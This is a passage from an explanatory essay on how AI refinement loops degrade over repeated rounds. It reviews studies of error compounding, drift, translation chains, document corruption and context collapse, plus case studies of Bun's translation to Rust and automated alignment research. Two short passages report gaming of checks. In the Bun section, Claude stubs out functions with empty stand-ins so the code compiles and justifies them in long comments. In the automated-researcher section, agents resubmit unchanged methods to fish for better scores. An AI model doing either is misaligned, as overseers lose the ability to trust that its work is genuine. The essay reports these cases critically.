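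The equation for errors and repairs gives a rough idea of why. Given a wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B found the right answer to an AIME 2024 problem 17.5% of the time, so r is about .175. A fresh attempt succeeded 51.9% of the time. For the loop to settle above 51.9%, the model would have to spoil less than about 16% of its right answers per round (e below about .16). This is only an illustration, because the wrong drafts came from other models and the problems differ in difficulty.

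GPT-OSS-20B was among the models with the most severe contextual drag, so its decline shows that models can get worse, but not that they usually do. The newer models that Stav and colleagues tested mostly improved their answers, though they had only one chance to revise them.

In the cat experiments, the generator had to read the faulty drawing's code in every round, whoever was leading, so contextual drag could have affected it in both kinds of chain. It may also have affected GPT-5 as instructor, since ratings in GPT-5's chains declined measurably when it could see the code and stayed flat when it saw only the picture. But Cheng and colleagues studied models solving problems, not criticising drawings, and GPT-5 was one of the least affected.

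### A history full of errors

A loop can also expose a model to its own past errors. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns many five-letter words a whole number each, between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn almost perfectly right. But the best of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, answering without written-out reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. By the simple formula, a constant error rate of about 5% per turn would produce that result. The actual error rate rose as the turns went by, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already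 wrong.

The conversation gets longer with every turn, and that alone could make a model less accurate. To separate the effects of length and errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose how many were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, so the conversation was always the same length.

Accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is the effect of length. It fell further the more wrong answers the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they still made more errors when the history contained wrong answers.

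A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most plausible way. The most plausible entry after a series of correct totals is another correct total, but if the series is full of mistakes, another mistake fits the pattern.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may train models to solve the task and not just to continue the text, and these models' earlier reasoning is also removed from the conversation, so they work through each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to show their working was not enough to remove the effect of earlier errors.

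This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose reasoning models did considerably worse when given wrong drafts, but the tasks differ. A model that keeps a running total can ignore its old answers and work the sum out again. The models in *Contextual Drag* were told to read and check a draft that contained a whole line of argument. A generator that revises a drawing can't ignore the old code either, so *Contextual Drag* is probably the better guide to refinement loops.

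Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs by agents on more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates depend on how they interpreted other people's notes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better method.

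### Fresh starts, filtered drafts and parallel attempts

If old errors are the problem, removing them from the model's input should help. The fewer recent turns Sinha and colleagues let a Gemma3 model see, the longer it stayed accurate. This works only when the latest state contains everything the next step needs. In the cat experiments, each call already received only the current work. A long record of failed instructions therefore can't explain the decline in the AI-led chains, and any harm from earlier errors must have come through the drawing itself.

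Asking the model to check itself worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their last total before continuing, some Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The reasoning models improved very little and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A more careful approach is to clean the draft before using it. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways. In the first, the model revised the draft to improve it. In the second, it wrote a general strategy for the problem and then kept only those steps of the draft that were correct and useful. Here are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, again as percentages of correct answers:

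| Test | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 58.6 | 20.5 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 47.0 | 16.9 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| CRUXEval-I (code) | 61.3 | 42.4 | 61.2 | 49.7 |

Both methods recovered much of the loss, but in most cases the model would have scored higher without the draft. Cleaning also at least doubles the compute required. Filtering worked better with some other models, and raised Nemotron-32B's score on HMMT 2025 from 80.4% with no draft to 92.0%.

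Training also helped, but only partly. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 pairs of problems and drafts, half of them with correct drafts, to reuse a draft it judged correct and to start over if it found an error. Its score when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

The simplest remedy is to start over. This is easy for a mathematics problem, where a new attempt takes one call, but it is wasteful for a large program, where most of the old work is sound. In the cat experiments, the AI-led drawings scored better in the first three rounds than in the last three, so a new drawing would on average have been better than the fifteenth revision.

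Parallel sampling makes several fresh starts. Cheng and colleagues found steady gains with majority voting, and Huang and colleagues had earlier found that a vote over separate answers beat a debate between copies of the same model. But when Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma3 model vote on its answer at every turn of the running total, the gain was marginal. The likely reason is that all the votes in a turn came from the same conversation, with the same errors in it, while Cheng and colleagues had the model solve each problem from the beginning.

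Voting also needs answers that can match. Ten drawings of a cat will never be identical, so picking the best one again requires a reliable selector. Separate attempts are also not always better than revision. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with molecules, revising with well-informed comments clearly beat making many separate attempts.

### People inherit errors too

The cat experiments provide some evidence that early damage lasts. Hu and colleagues write that in chains that mixed people and GPT-5, even limited AI guidance could push the work in a direction that later human input could not fully correct. But GPT-5 took its turns at random throughout these chains, so it could do new damage after every human repair. The results don't separate this new damage from damage left over from earlier rounds.

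Swapping instructors halfway through would show whether inherited errors or the current instructor matters more. People could continue from the round-eight drawings in the AI-led chains, and GPT-5 could continue from those in the human-led chains. If inherited errors are the main cause, people should have trouble improving the drawings for some time. If the drawings start to improve as soon as people take over, the current instructor matters more.

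The main results are evidence that inherited errors alone don't explain the decline. People in the human-led chains also inherited earlier drawings, usually somebody else's, and used the same generator, yet their ratings rose over the rounds. Ratings also rose for people who worked alone and inherited their own mistakes, although the correlation with round number is only +.12 in the second version of the study.

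Even without a selector, when every bad revision went straight to the next person, the human-led chains finished at 2.26, well above the AI-led chains with a selector. Inherited errors can explain why damage lasts, but not why people, unlike GPT-5, repaired the drawings faster than the loop damaged them.

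## How the goal and the details are lost over rounds

A loop can also go wrong without any single bad step. Suppose the instructor asks for slightly softer fur and slightly larger eyes in every round. Each drawing follows its instruction and looks much like the one before, but after ten rounds the tabby looks like a plush toy. This is drift, the movement of the work or its instructions away from the original goal.

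Unlike error compounding, drift doesn't need an initial error such as the fused paws. It only requires that each round works from the last version and that nobody looks at the goal again. The data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, applies to such chains. If version 2 depends on the original only through version 1, it can't contain more information about the original than version 1 does. A detail that one round leaves out is lost unless a later round guesses it or someone supplies it again from outside.

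### Measuring drift

Javaji and colleagues measure drift by turning each version into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Hu and colleagues used to compare instructions. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Drift from origin is one minus the similarity between the first version, V(1), and the current one, V(t):

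drift(t) = 1 − V(1)·V(t) / (|V(1)| |V(t)|)

Real embeddings have many more numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the first version is (3, 4) and the current one is (4, 3), the products add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = .96 and the drift is 1 − .96 = .04. A later version at (5, 0) would have a similarity of 15/25 = .60 and a drift of .40.

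Applying the same formula to two consecutive versions gives the size of one step, which Javaji and colleagues call volatility. Small steps can add up quickly. A step of .02 is a turn of about 11.5 degrees, and five of them in the same direction make about 57 degrees, a drift of .46. Comparing each version only with the one before would show almost no change. If the steps cancel out, the drift stays close to zero.

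The measure uses the first version as a stand-in for the goal. This works when the first version is good, but the first cat drawings were poor, so a successful chain had to move away from them. The human ratings in the cat experiments are a better measure of drift because they compare each drawing with the goal itself. Embeddings can also miss small changes that matter. For example, renaming one variable hardly alters a program's meaning but can make every test fail.

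### Twelve turns without the task

Javaji and colleagues ran loops in which the model saw the task only once. They gave 50 problems in each of three areas (research ideas, code and mathematics) to GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each area, they used three vague fixed instructions and two specific ones, such as a request for faster or more readable code.

One research idea shows how a goal can disappear. The first prompt asked Claude for an idea about ocean currents that was original, feasible and clear, in 100 to 200 words. Claude proposed swarms of small sensors that follow the currents and map them. In each later turn, Claude received only its last answer and a request to make the idea more novel and surprising. The sensors became engineered plankton by turn two and quantum-entangled organisms by turn three. By turn twelve, Claude was describing the ocean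 as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini model rated the first idea 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility, and rated the last idea 9 for originality and 1 for feasibility.

Claude followed its instruction at every turn, but only the first prompt included the requirement that the idea be feasible. When the instruction itself included a request for practical and feasible ideas, Claude's ideas had nearly perfect feasibility scores by turn eight.

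The steep fall in coding is harder to interpret because the tests check the code against a task that the model could no longer see. A model that renames a variable, or builds a larger program around the original few lines, may write sensible code that still fails because it lacks something the test checks for. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times the length of its first versions, and GPT-OSS-20B's grew to up to 34 times.

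We don't know how much of the fall comes from the missing task, because Javaji and colleagues did not test a condition that kept the task in every prompt. In the one coding run they describe turn by turn, Llama's code passed on ten of the twelve turns. One failure came from an undefined function name, which the task description might have prevented. The other was an ordinary mistake, a piece of text with no closing quotation marks. Repeating the runs with the task in every prompt would settle the question.

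The missing task did less harm in mathematics, where Llama improved a great deal. A written solution usually mentions what is being solved for, so some of the task may have survived in the work. Llama's results also depended heavily on the instruction. After twelve turns, it got about 82% right when told to elaborate on each step, 34% and 44% with two of the vague instructions, and no more than 22% with the other two.

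The 82% result should be checked before anyone relies on it. The problems were olympiad-level, and a small model that at first solved about 7% of them finished ahead of Claude, which reached 76% with the same instruction. A Gemini model graded the responses, with the correct answers in its prompt.

Mathematics runs could also lose a right answer. On one problem, Claude was told only to improve its solution. It found the right answer on turn three, kept it for four turns, and then returned to a wrong one for the last six. The loop had no step for selecting the better version and keeping it.

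### The telephone game

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models do something similar by translating English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The prompt always asked for a translation that preserved all the meaning, and each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original.

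Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000 after a large rock fell from it. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car, and there had been an explosion. Most changes from one round to the next were small, but together they reversed who did the damage and who paid.

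To measure the loss, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each version into individual facts and score it by the share that the original supported. On the news stories, Llama's score fell about four times as fast with Thai as with French. They suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. When two models shared the work and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, the original supported only about 5% of the facts after ten rounds.

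Combining models did not reliably help. With French, a chain that switched at random between Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than either model alone. With Thai, it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Stricter prompts, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, preserved more of the facts.

All the models in this study had between seven and nine billion parameters and are now old, so their rates of loss are probably a poor guide to current models. Translation is still a useful test case because the goal is simple, and the model only has to preserve the content, not improve it.

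### Documents that models edit repeatedly

Newer models also lose details when they edit a document many times. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each test used pairs of instructions that undo each other, so a perfect editor would end up with the original document. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back into one file in date order.

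Ten such round trips make 20 edits. A program written for each field compared the result with the original. The one for recipes ignored the order of ingredients but penalised a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter. The table shows the average score for some of the models, where 100 means the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
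| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT-5, the model from the cat experiments, lost more than half. After two edits it was level with Kimi K2.5, but after twenty it was almost 16 points behind, so a short test would not have shown the difference between them. Newer models did much better, though even the best lost about a fifth.

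Much of the apparent drift in these averages comes from a small number of large failures in different places. Most round trips did almost no damage, but a few lowered the score by 10 points or more. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to these large failures, and GPT-5 had at least one in 71.5% of its runs. This matters in practice because someone who compares each version with the last can notice a sudden drop but not a gradual decline.

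The accidents may still be hard to spot, because the best models mostly left content in place but got it wrong, while the weaker ones mostly deleted it. Reorganising a whole document was harder than making local changes, and long documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving it tools to write files and run code did not help, at least in a basic set-up, where it averaged 68.3. It still wrote out files itself about as often as it used code to change them.

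Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning Python files almost intact after 20 edits. Repeated editing therefore doesn't have to ruin code when every edit comes with a clear instruction. This makes it more likely that the missing task and the vague requests caused much of the fall in Javaji and colleagues' coding runs, although the two studies used different models and scored the code differently.

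Nobody inspected the documents between edits or asked for repairs, so the test shows how much damage a generator does when nobody corrects it. A refinement loop also includes a chance to correct that damage. In the human-led cat chains, the generator could do similar damage, but the next person could see the result and ask for a correction.

### Notes that a model rewrites

Some agents keep notes on what has worked and read them before each new task. If a model rewrites all the notes after every task, it can lose most of them in a single rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. Their example comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122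 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes.

The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text and left the agent worse off than if it had never kept notes. But this is a single case, and the scores are less precise than they look. The percentages fit a test of 168 tasks, in which case the agent would have solved five more tasks with the long notes than with none, and sixteen fewer after the rewrite than before it. The gain could easily be chance. The fall is more convincing, but it would be good to see it in other runs.

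Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called ACE, is to stop asking a model for the whole file. It divides the work as follows:

1. A model attempts a task and marks which notes were helpful or misleading.
2. A second call to the model reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call turns the lessons into short new entries.
4. An ordinary program adds the entries to the file, updates a count of how often each one helped or did harm, and removes near-duplicates.

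The model doesn't have to reproduce the old notes, so it can't shorten them by accident. The average of four AppWorld scores was 42.4% without notes, 46.4% with the prompt optimizer GEPA, and 59.4% with the notes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their system without the item-by-item updates. On the easier of the two AppWorld test sets, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks with no notes, 67.3% with notes but no item-by-item updates, and 76.2% with both. Most of the benefit depended on how the system saved the lessons. This is good evidence that repeatedly rewriting instructions can destroy useful lessons that the model writing them has learned.

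But a program that preserves good entries also preserves bad ones, unless the counts expose them. In AppWorld, the agent can learn from whether its code runs, and the average still reached 57.2% when the system had no access to correct answers. Financial labelling gives no such signal. On one labelling test, a model scored 70.7% without notes. Updating the notes after each question raised the score to 76.7% when the system saw the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading feedback can pollute the notes. On a second financial test, however, the notes raised the score from 67.5% to 78.5% even without correct answers.

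In a deliberate sabotage experiment, a model wrote harmful lessons at every step, and the score on the labelling test fell to 66.7%, from 78.3% without sabotage. When the model wrote them only at every fifth step, the score was 76.1%. Occasional bad lessons did little harm, but feedback that is wrong most of the time would probably make the notes worse than having none.

The cat chains kept no notes, so context collapse can't have caused their decline. But the generator returned a new version of the drawing's code in every round, and local changes might have protected the parts that were already right. Local changes don't always help, though, because they made the drawings produced by Perlman and colleagues' small models less similar to the reference.

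### What the chains converge to

A chain with a fixed instruction u settles when the generator returns the version it was given, so that G(x, u) = x. Mohamed and colleagues came close to this when they set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, almost to zero. Llama's translations through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. With so little chance involved, the same text produces the same output, so a text that comes back unchanged once will keep coming back unchanged. At the highest temperature they tried, the translations kept losing facts.

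Other chains settled only after losing nearly all the facts. With four intermediate languages, the share of matching facts was about 5% after 10 rounds and 4% after 100. Laban and colleagues saw something similar in a small test of nine image-editing models. The best models scored between 55 and 63 after two edits and about 30 after twenty, with most of the loss in the first eight edits. Text documents took longer to settle. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score had fallen below 60, and the model was still losing content, though more slowly than at the start.

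The final versions also differ between models. Llama's research ideas became repetitive, and by turn twelve less than 9% of its two- and three-word phrases were new. Claude's ideas continued to include new phrases, but its programs kept getting longer. Instructions can also become short and generic. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which optimizers for test-writing prompts repeatedly produced nearly the same sentence, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

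Different chains can settle at different end points, depending on the model's tendencies and the fixed instruction. A loop that has stopped changing therefore hasn't necessarily achieved the goal. There is reason to expect a chain to settle near the goal only if it includes fresh information about the goal or a check based on it.

### The comparison with model collapse

A similar loss, called model collapse, can happen in training. Mohamed and colleagues describe how the rare parts of the original data disappear, and Javaji and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues as evidence of the collapse.

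Rare details can disappear by chance, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 1 text in a collection of 100 describes a cat without a tail, and a model trained on the collection can only reproduce texts it has seen. To train the next model, someone draws 100 texts at random from the first model's output. The chance that none of them describes the tailless cat is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, no later model in the series can learn about the cat.

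Javaji and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that adding model-written data to the original data, instead of replacing the original, can avoid the collapse. In the example, the tailless cat then stays in the collection no matter how many new texts are added. However, a later theoretical paper by Barzilai and Shamir showed that collapse can still occur under certain conditions.

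In both model collapse and drift, each step gets its information about the original only from the previous step's output. The corresponding remedy for a refinement loop is to include the original task, document or picture in every round. Model collapse damages the model, while drift damages only the work and the instructions, so anyone who has kept the originals can start again with the same model.

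In the cat experiments, however, the ratings fell even though GPT-5 had the reference picture every time it wrote an instruction. Its long instructions also gave the generator far more information about the target than people's short ones did. Loss of the goal is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the two kinds of chain.

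## Fourth view: the collapse is a weakness of particular models and set-ups

The fourth view attributes the decline to particular models and set-ups, whereas poor instructions, missing checks and inherited errors could hurt a loop whichever model runs it. Hu and colleagues measured a clear decline with one 2025 model, GPT-5, on an unusual task and with a prompt that barely asked for corrections. A better model or set-up might remove the decline, in which case their result would show little about AI-written instructions in general.

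Some evidence already supports this view. GPT-5 lost far less accuracy than smaller models after reading a wrong draft, and newer models did less damage than GPT-5 to documents they edited repeatedly. Several accounts from 2026 also describe models that directed other models, or their own experiments, for days and produced useful work. If their work kept improving for that long, AI-written instructions don't necessarily make results worse after a few rounds.

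### Claude and Gemini in the same loop

Hu and colleagues repeated the main AI-led condition, first with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with Gemini 3 Pro as both instructor and selector. (One label in their appendix says Claude 4.6, but the text says 4.5.) Both models read the drawing's code, as GPT-5 had done. GPT-5 still generated all the drawings, so any difference should come from the instructing and selecting.

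| Instructor and selector | Chains | Average rating, rounds 13–15 | r | 95% range of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 2.70 | +.25 | +.16 to +.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 2.25 | +.02 | −.14 to +.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 1.81 | −.08 | −.23 to +.07 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 1.68 | −.23 | −.31 to −.13 |

(The averages for people and GPT-5 are the derived values from before.)

None of the three models produced a measurable improvement, and only GPT-5 produced a clear decline. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither the performance gap nor the "collapse effect" is specific to a single model. They are right about the gap, but if "collapse" means a measured decline, they have shown it only for GPT-5.

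Claude's chains closed a little over half of the final gap between GPT-5 and people. Their trend was flat, so they probably also started at about 2.25, close to where the human-led chains started (about 2.19). Claude apparently kept the drawings about as good as they were at first.

Even the plateau is uncertain. For people who worked alone, ratings correlated with round number at +.12, which is well inside Claude's range. Ten chains are therefore too few to rule out that Claude improved the drawings about as steadily as one person does. Gemini's range includes both a mild decline and a mild gain, and its final average was so low that its ratings had little room to fall.

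Hu and colleagues note that the gap was smaller with a more advanced model and suggest that it may shrink further as models improve. That is plausible, but Gemini 3 Pro, which also came out after GPT-5, finished only 0.13 points higher. The experiment changed the instructor and the selector together, so it doesn't show whether Claude wrote better instructions or made better choices.

### Drawing with newer models and other set-ups

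Nobody seems to have repeated these chains with a model from mid-2026 or later. Perlman and colleagues did use GPT-5.6 in their SVG loops, but they show only example pictures of a robot painting and report no scores for the model, so we don't know whether it would improve a drawing over many rounds.

There is more evidence about changes to the set-up. Wang and colleagues trained a model to act as both critic and generator. Over three rounds, its FID fell from 29.76 to 26.18 (lower is better), and its scores for aesthetic quality and predicted human preference rose steadily. Untrained GPT-5 improved its FID by almost as much in the same loop, but not all of its gains lasted. Training seems to have improved the model's starting point and the steadiness of its progress more than the size of its gain per round.

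Two other designs give the model better information about what is wrong. *RefineSVG* (2026) uses the same task as the cat experiments, copying a picture in SVG. A program renders the drawing, compares it with the target and produces a map of the differences, which the model uses to correct the code. The map shows where the drawing is wrong, which would otherwise be part of the instructor's job.

In *GVR-Coder* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reads the original request and the code, looks at the rendered picture, and suggests specific repairs to a separate model. The paper justifies this step on the grounds that a single quality score can teach a model whether a drawing is good, but not where or why it is faulty. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models that failed to improve the cat drawings. In that case it was not shown a rendered drawing or asked to list faults, so its poor result may be due as much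 to the set-up as to the model.

### Translating Bun

The largest success with models directing models comes from software. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it in 11 days into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his account is also a favourable story about his employer's product.

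Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into the main written guide. Other Claude sessions wrote a second guide about how long each piece of memory must last. Further sessions reviewed both guides, and Sumner read them too. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

After that, models did most of the instructing. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each of which started many Claude sessions and passed work between them. In a typical round:

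1. One session wrote or repaired some code.
2. Two reviewers, in separate sessions, looked for faults. They saw only the changes, and their prompt told them to assume the code was wrong.
3. Another session applied their corrections.

At the peak, about 64 sessions worked at once.

Besides the reviewers, the compiler and then Bun's existing tests checked the new program. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided up and fixed. The team had written the tests in a third language, so the same tests could check both the old program and the new one. On one platform there were 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

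The models could also refer to the old Zig code, which defined the right behaviour in great detail, while the generator in the cat experiments had no such reference.

Even so, one loop went wrong in a way that its check couldn't detect. Sumner had asked Claude to make the code compile, and Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions later, but a person noticed the problem first.

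Sumner also made the big decisions, including to translate everything at once and to keep the new code close to the old. He watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and, when something failed, had Claude change the workflow instead of repairing the code by hand. Before merging the result, he checked that the tests were really running.

Bun puts the cost at about $165,000 in model use and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. It reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and broke after it), all since fixed. The new version has been part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since June 2026. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any public release, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the translation, though it doesn't show how good the code is.

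The regressions came from errors that the checks missed. In one case, a placeholder left in the translated code cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Neither the reviewers nor the tests caught it, and real projects hit the limit.

Bun is good evidence that models can guide a very long loop to a useful result. We can't tell from it how much of the success came from a stronger model, because nobody repeated the attempt with an older model, without the tests, or without Sumner.

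### Research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave models more freedom to choose their own direction. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs.

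Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The training changed the small model's weights but not the agents'.

For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

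closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores .60 and the trained one .80, the method has closed half the gap (.20/.40). Chen and colleagues combine the results from the n tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third test therefore gets zero, although its ordinary average would be 1/3. This stops an agent from succeeding by improving on one test and neglecting another. Methods that clearly harmed the small model's general abilities didn't count.

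The best score so far rose on all ten problems. That measure can never fall, so its rise alone would prove little, but later methods also tended to score higher than earlier ones. The top method for each problem beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had never seen.

People chose the problems, the tests and the rules, and the agents chose what to try. To find out whether human direction would help, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. They started 30 runs from these ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

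This is the strongest evidence here against a general need for human guidance. However, each researcher gave one idea at the start, and the agents could abandon it after a fair trial. That is a different kind of guidance from the corrections people gave in every round of the cat experiments.

The agents' best methods also beat the researchers' best ideas on all seven problems that had human ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

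Some agents tried to exploit that luck, so an external check needs some protection from the models it checks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, work that had no score to raise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 for its own model use and more money for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper.

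The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agent then planned the work, briefed subagents and sent its drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues repaired a fault in the agent software, gave each agent an extra day and asked for a more readable final draft, but did not steer the research.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and solving nearly all the technical problems themselves, but they drew large conclusions from small or artificial datasets.

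Results in the revision loop seem to have plateaued. One agent revised its paper through ten rounds of AI review and got a "Weak Reject" every time. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later named, so they were better instructors than GPT-5 was for the cat. But they listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never went back to try a fundamentally different approach.

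Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program. The model found better data, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. So the failure was not limited to Opus 4.8 or its agent program.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design. Still, comparing this experiment with the previous one is informative because both used Opus 4.8. The model's results improved over many rounds when it had a score to raise, but it got stuck when it didn't. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the score, but a lack of general ability can't fully explain it either.

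### Loops for matters of taste

A model could perhaps judge work of this kind if someone first told it what to look for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a system for both visual design and code, in which one agent plans a web application, another builds it and a third evaluates it, over sessions of several hours.

The engineer who designed it explains in Anthropic's own account that earlier versions, which relied on better prompts, had stopped improving. Design was harder for an evaluator to judge because it depends on taste, so the engineer first had to develop criteria that a model could use to grade it.

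People then contribute their judgement before the loop starts, by writing the criteria. GPT-5 wrote all the scoring guides in the cat experiments. Guides that people had written and tested might have worked better, but Hu and colleagues didn't try any.

### Telling ability from checking

The successful cases, like the results of prompt optimizers, show that AI-written instructions don't always make work worse over many rounds. But Bun had a compiler and tests, and the automated researchers had benchmarks, so neither case shows that models can guide work whose quality only people can judge.

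*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such work carries an extra danger. Research that people find hard to supervise may contain systematic errors that neither they nor the agents notice, and everyone may be confident in a wrong result. In a harmless example, GPT-5 failed to notice that the human-led drawings were better.

Combining a newer model with the similarity check suggested earlier for the cat experiments could separate greater ability from better checking. This would take four AI-led conditions:

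| | No outside score | A program keeps the drawing closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as instructor | the original condition | tests better checking |
| A much newer model as instructor | tests greater ability | tests both together |

In the left column, the same model would be both instructor and selector, as before. GPT-5 should remain the generator throughout, because a better generator could improve the drawings whichever model wrote the instructions. The trend in human ratings matters more than the final rating, since a newer model might start with a better description.

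If the newer model's drawings improved about as much as people's did over fifteen rounds without an outside score, greater ability would be enough. If they stayed flat while GPT-5's drawings improved with the score, the missing check would be the better explanation. If drawings improved only when the newer model also had the score, neither greater ability nor the score would be enough alone.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more research papers with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may provide part of this test. If the original researchers started to accept the papers, that would be good evidence that stronger models can guide open-ended work. But Kirgis and colleagues also plan to improve the software around the models, so they would need to run an older model in the new software to tell whether better results came from the models or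 the software.

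## Which role fails: instructing, selecting or executing

In the main comparison of the cat experiments, people replaced GPT-5 as instructor and selector at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered. Hu and colleagues ran four more experiments to separate the two roles. GPT-5 still generated every drawing.

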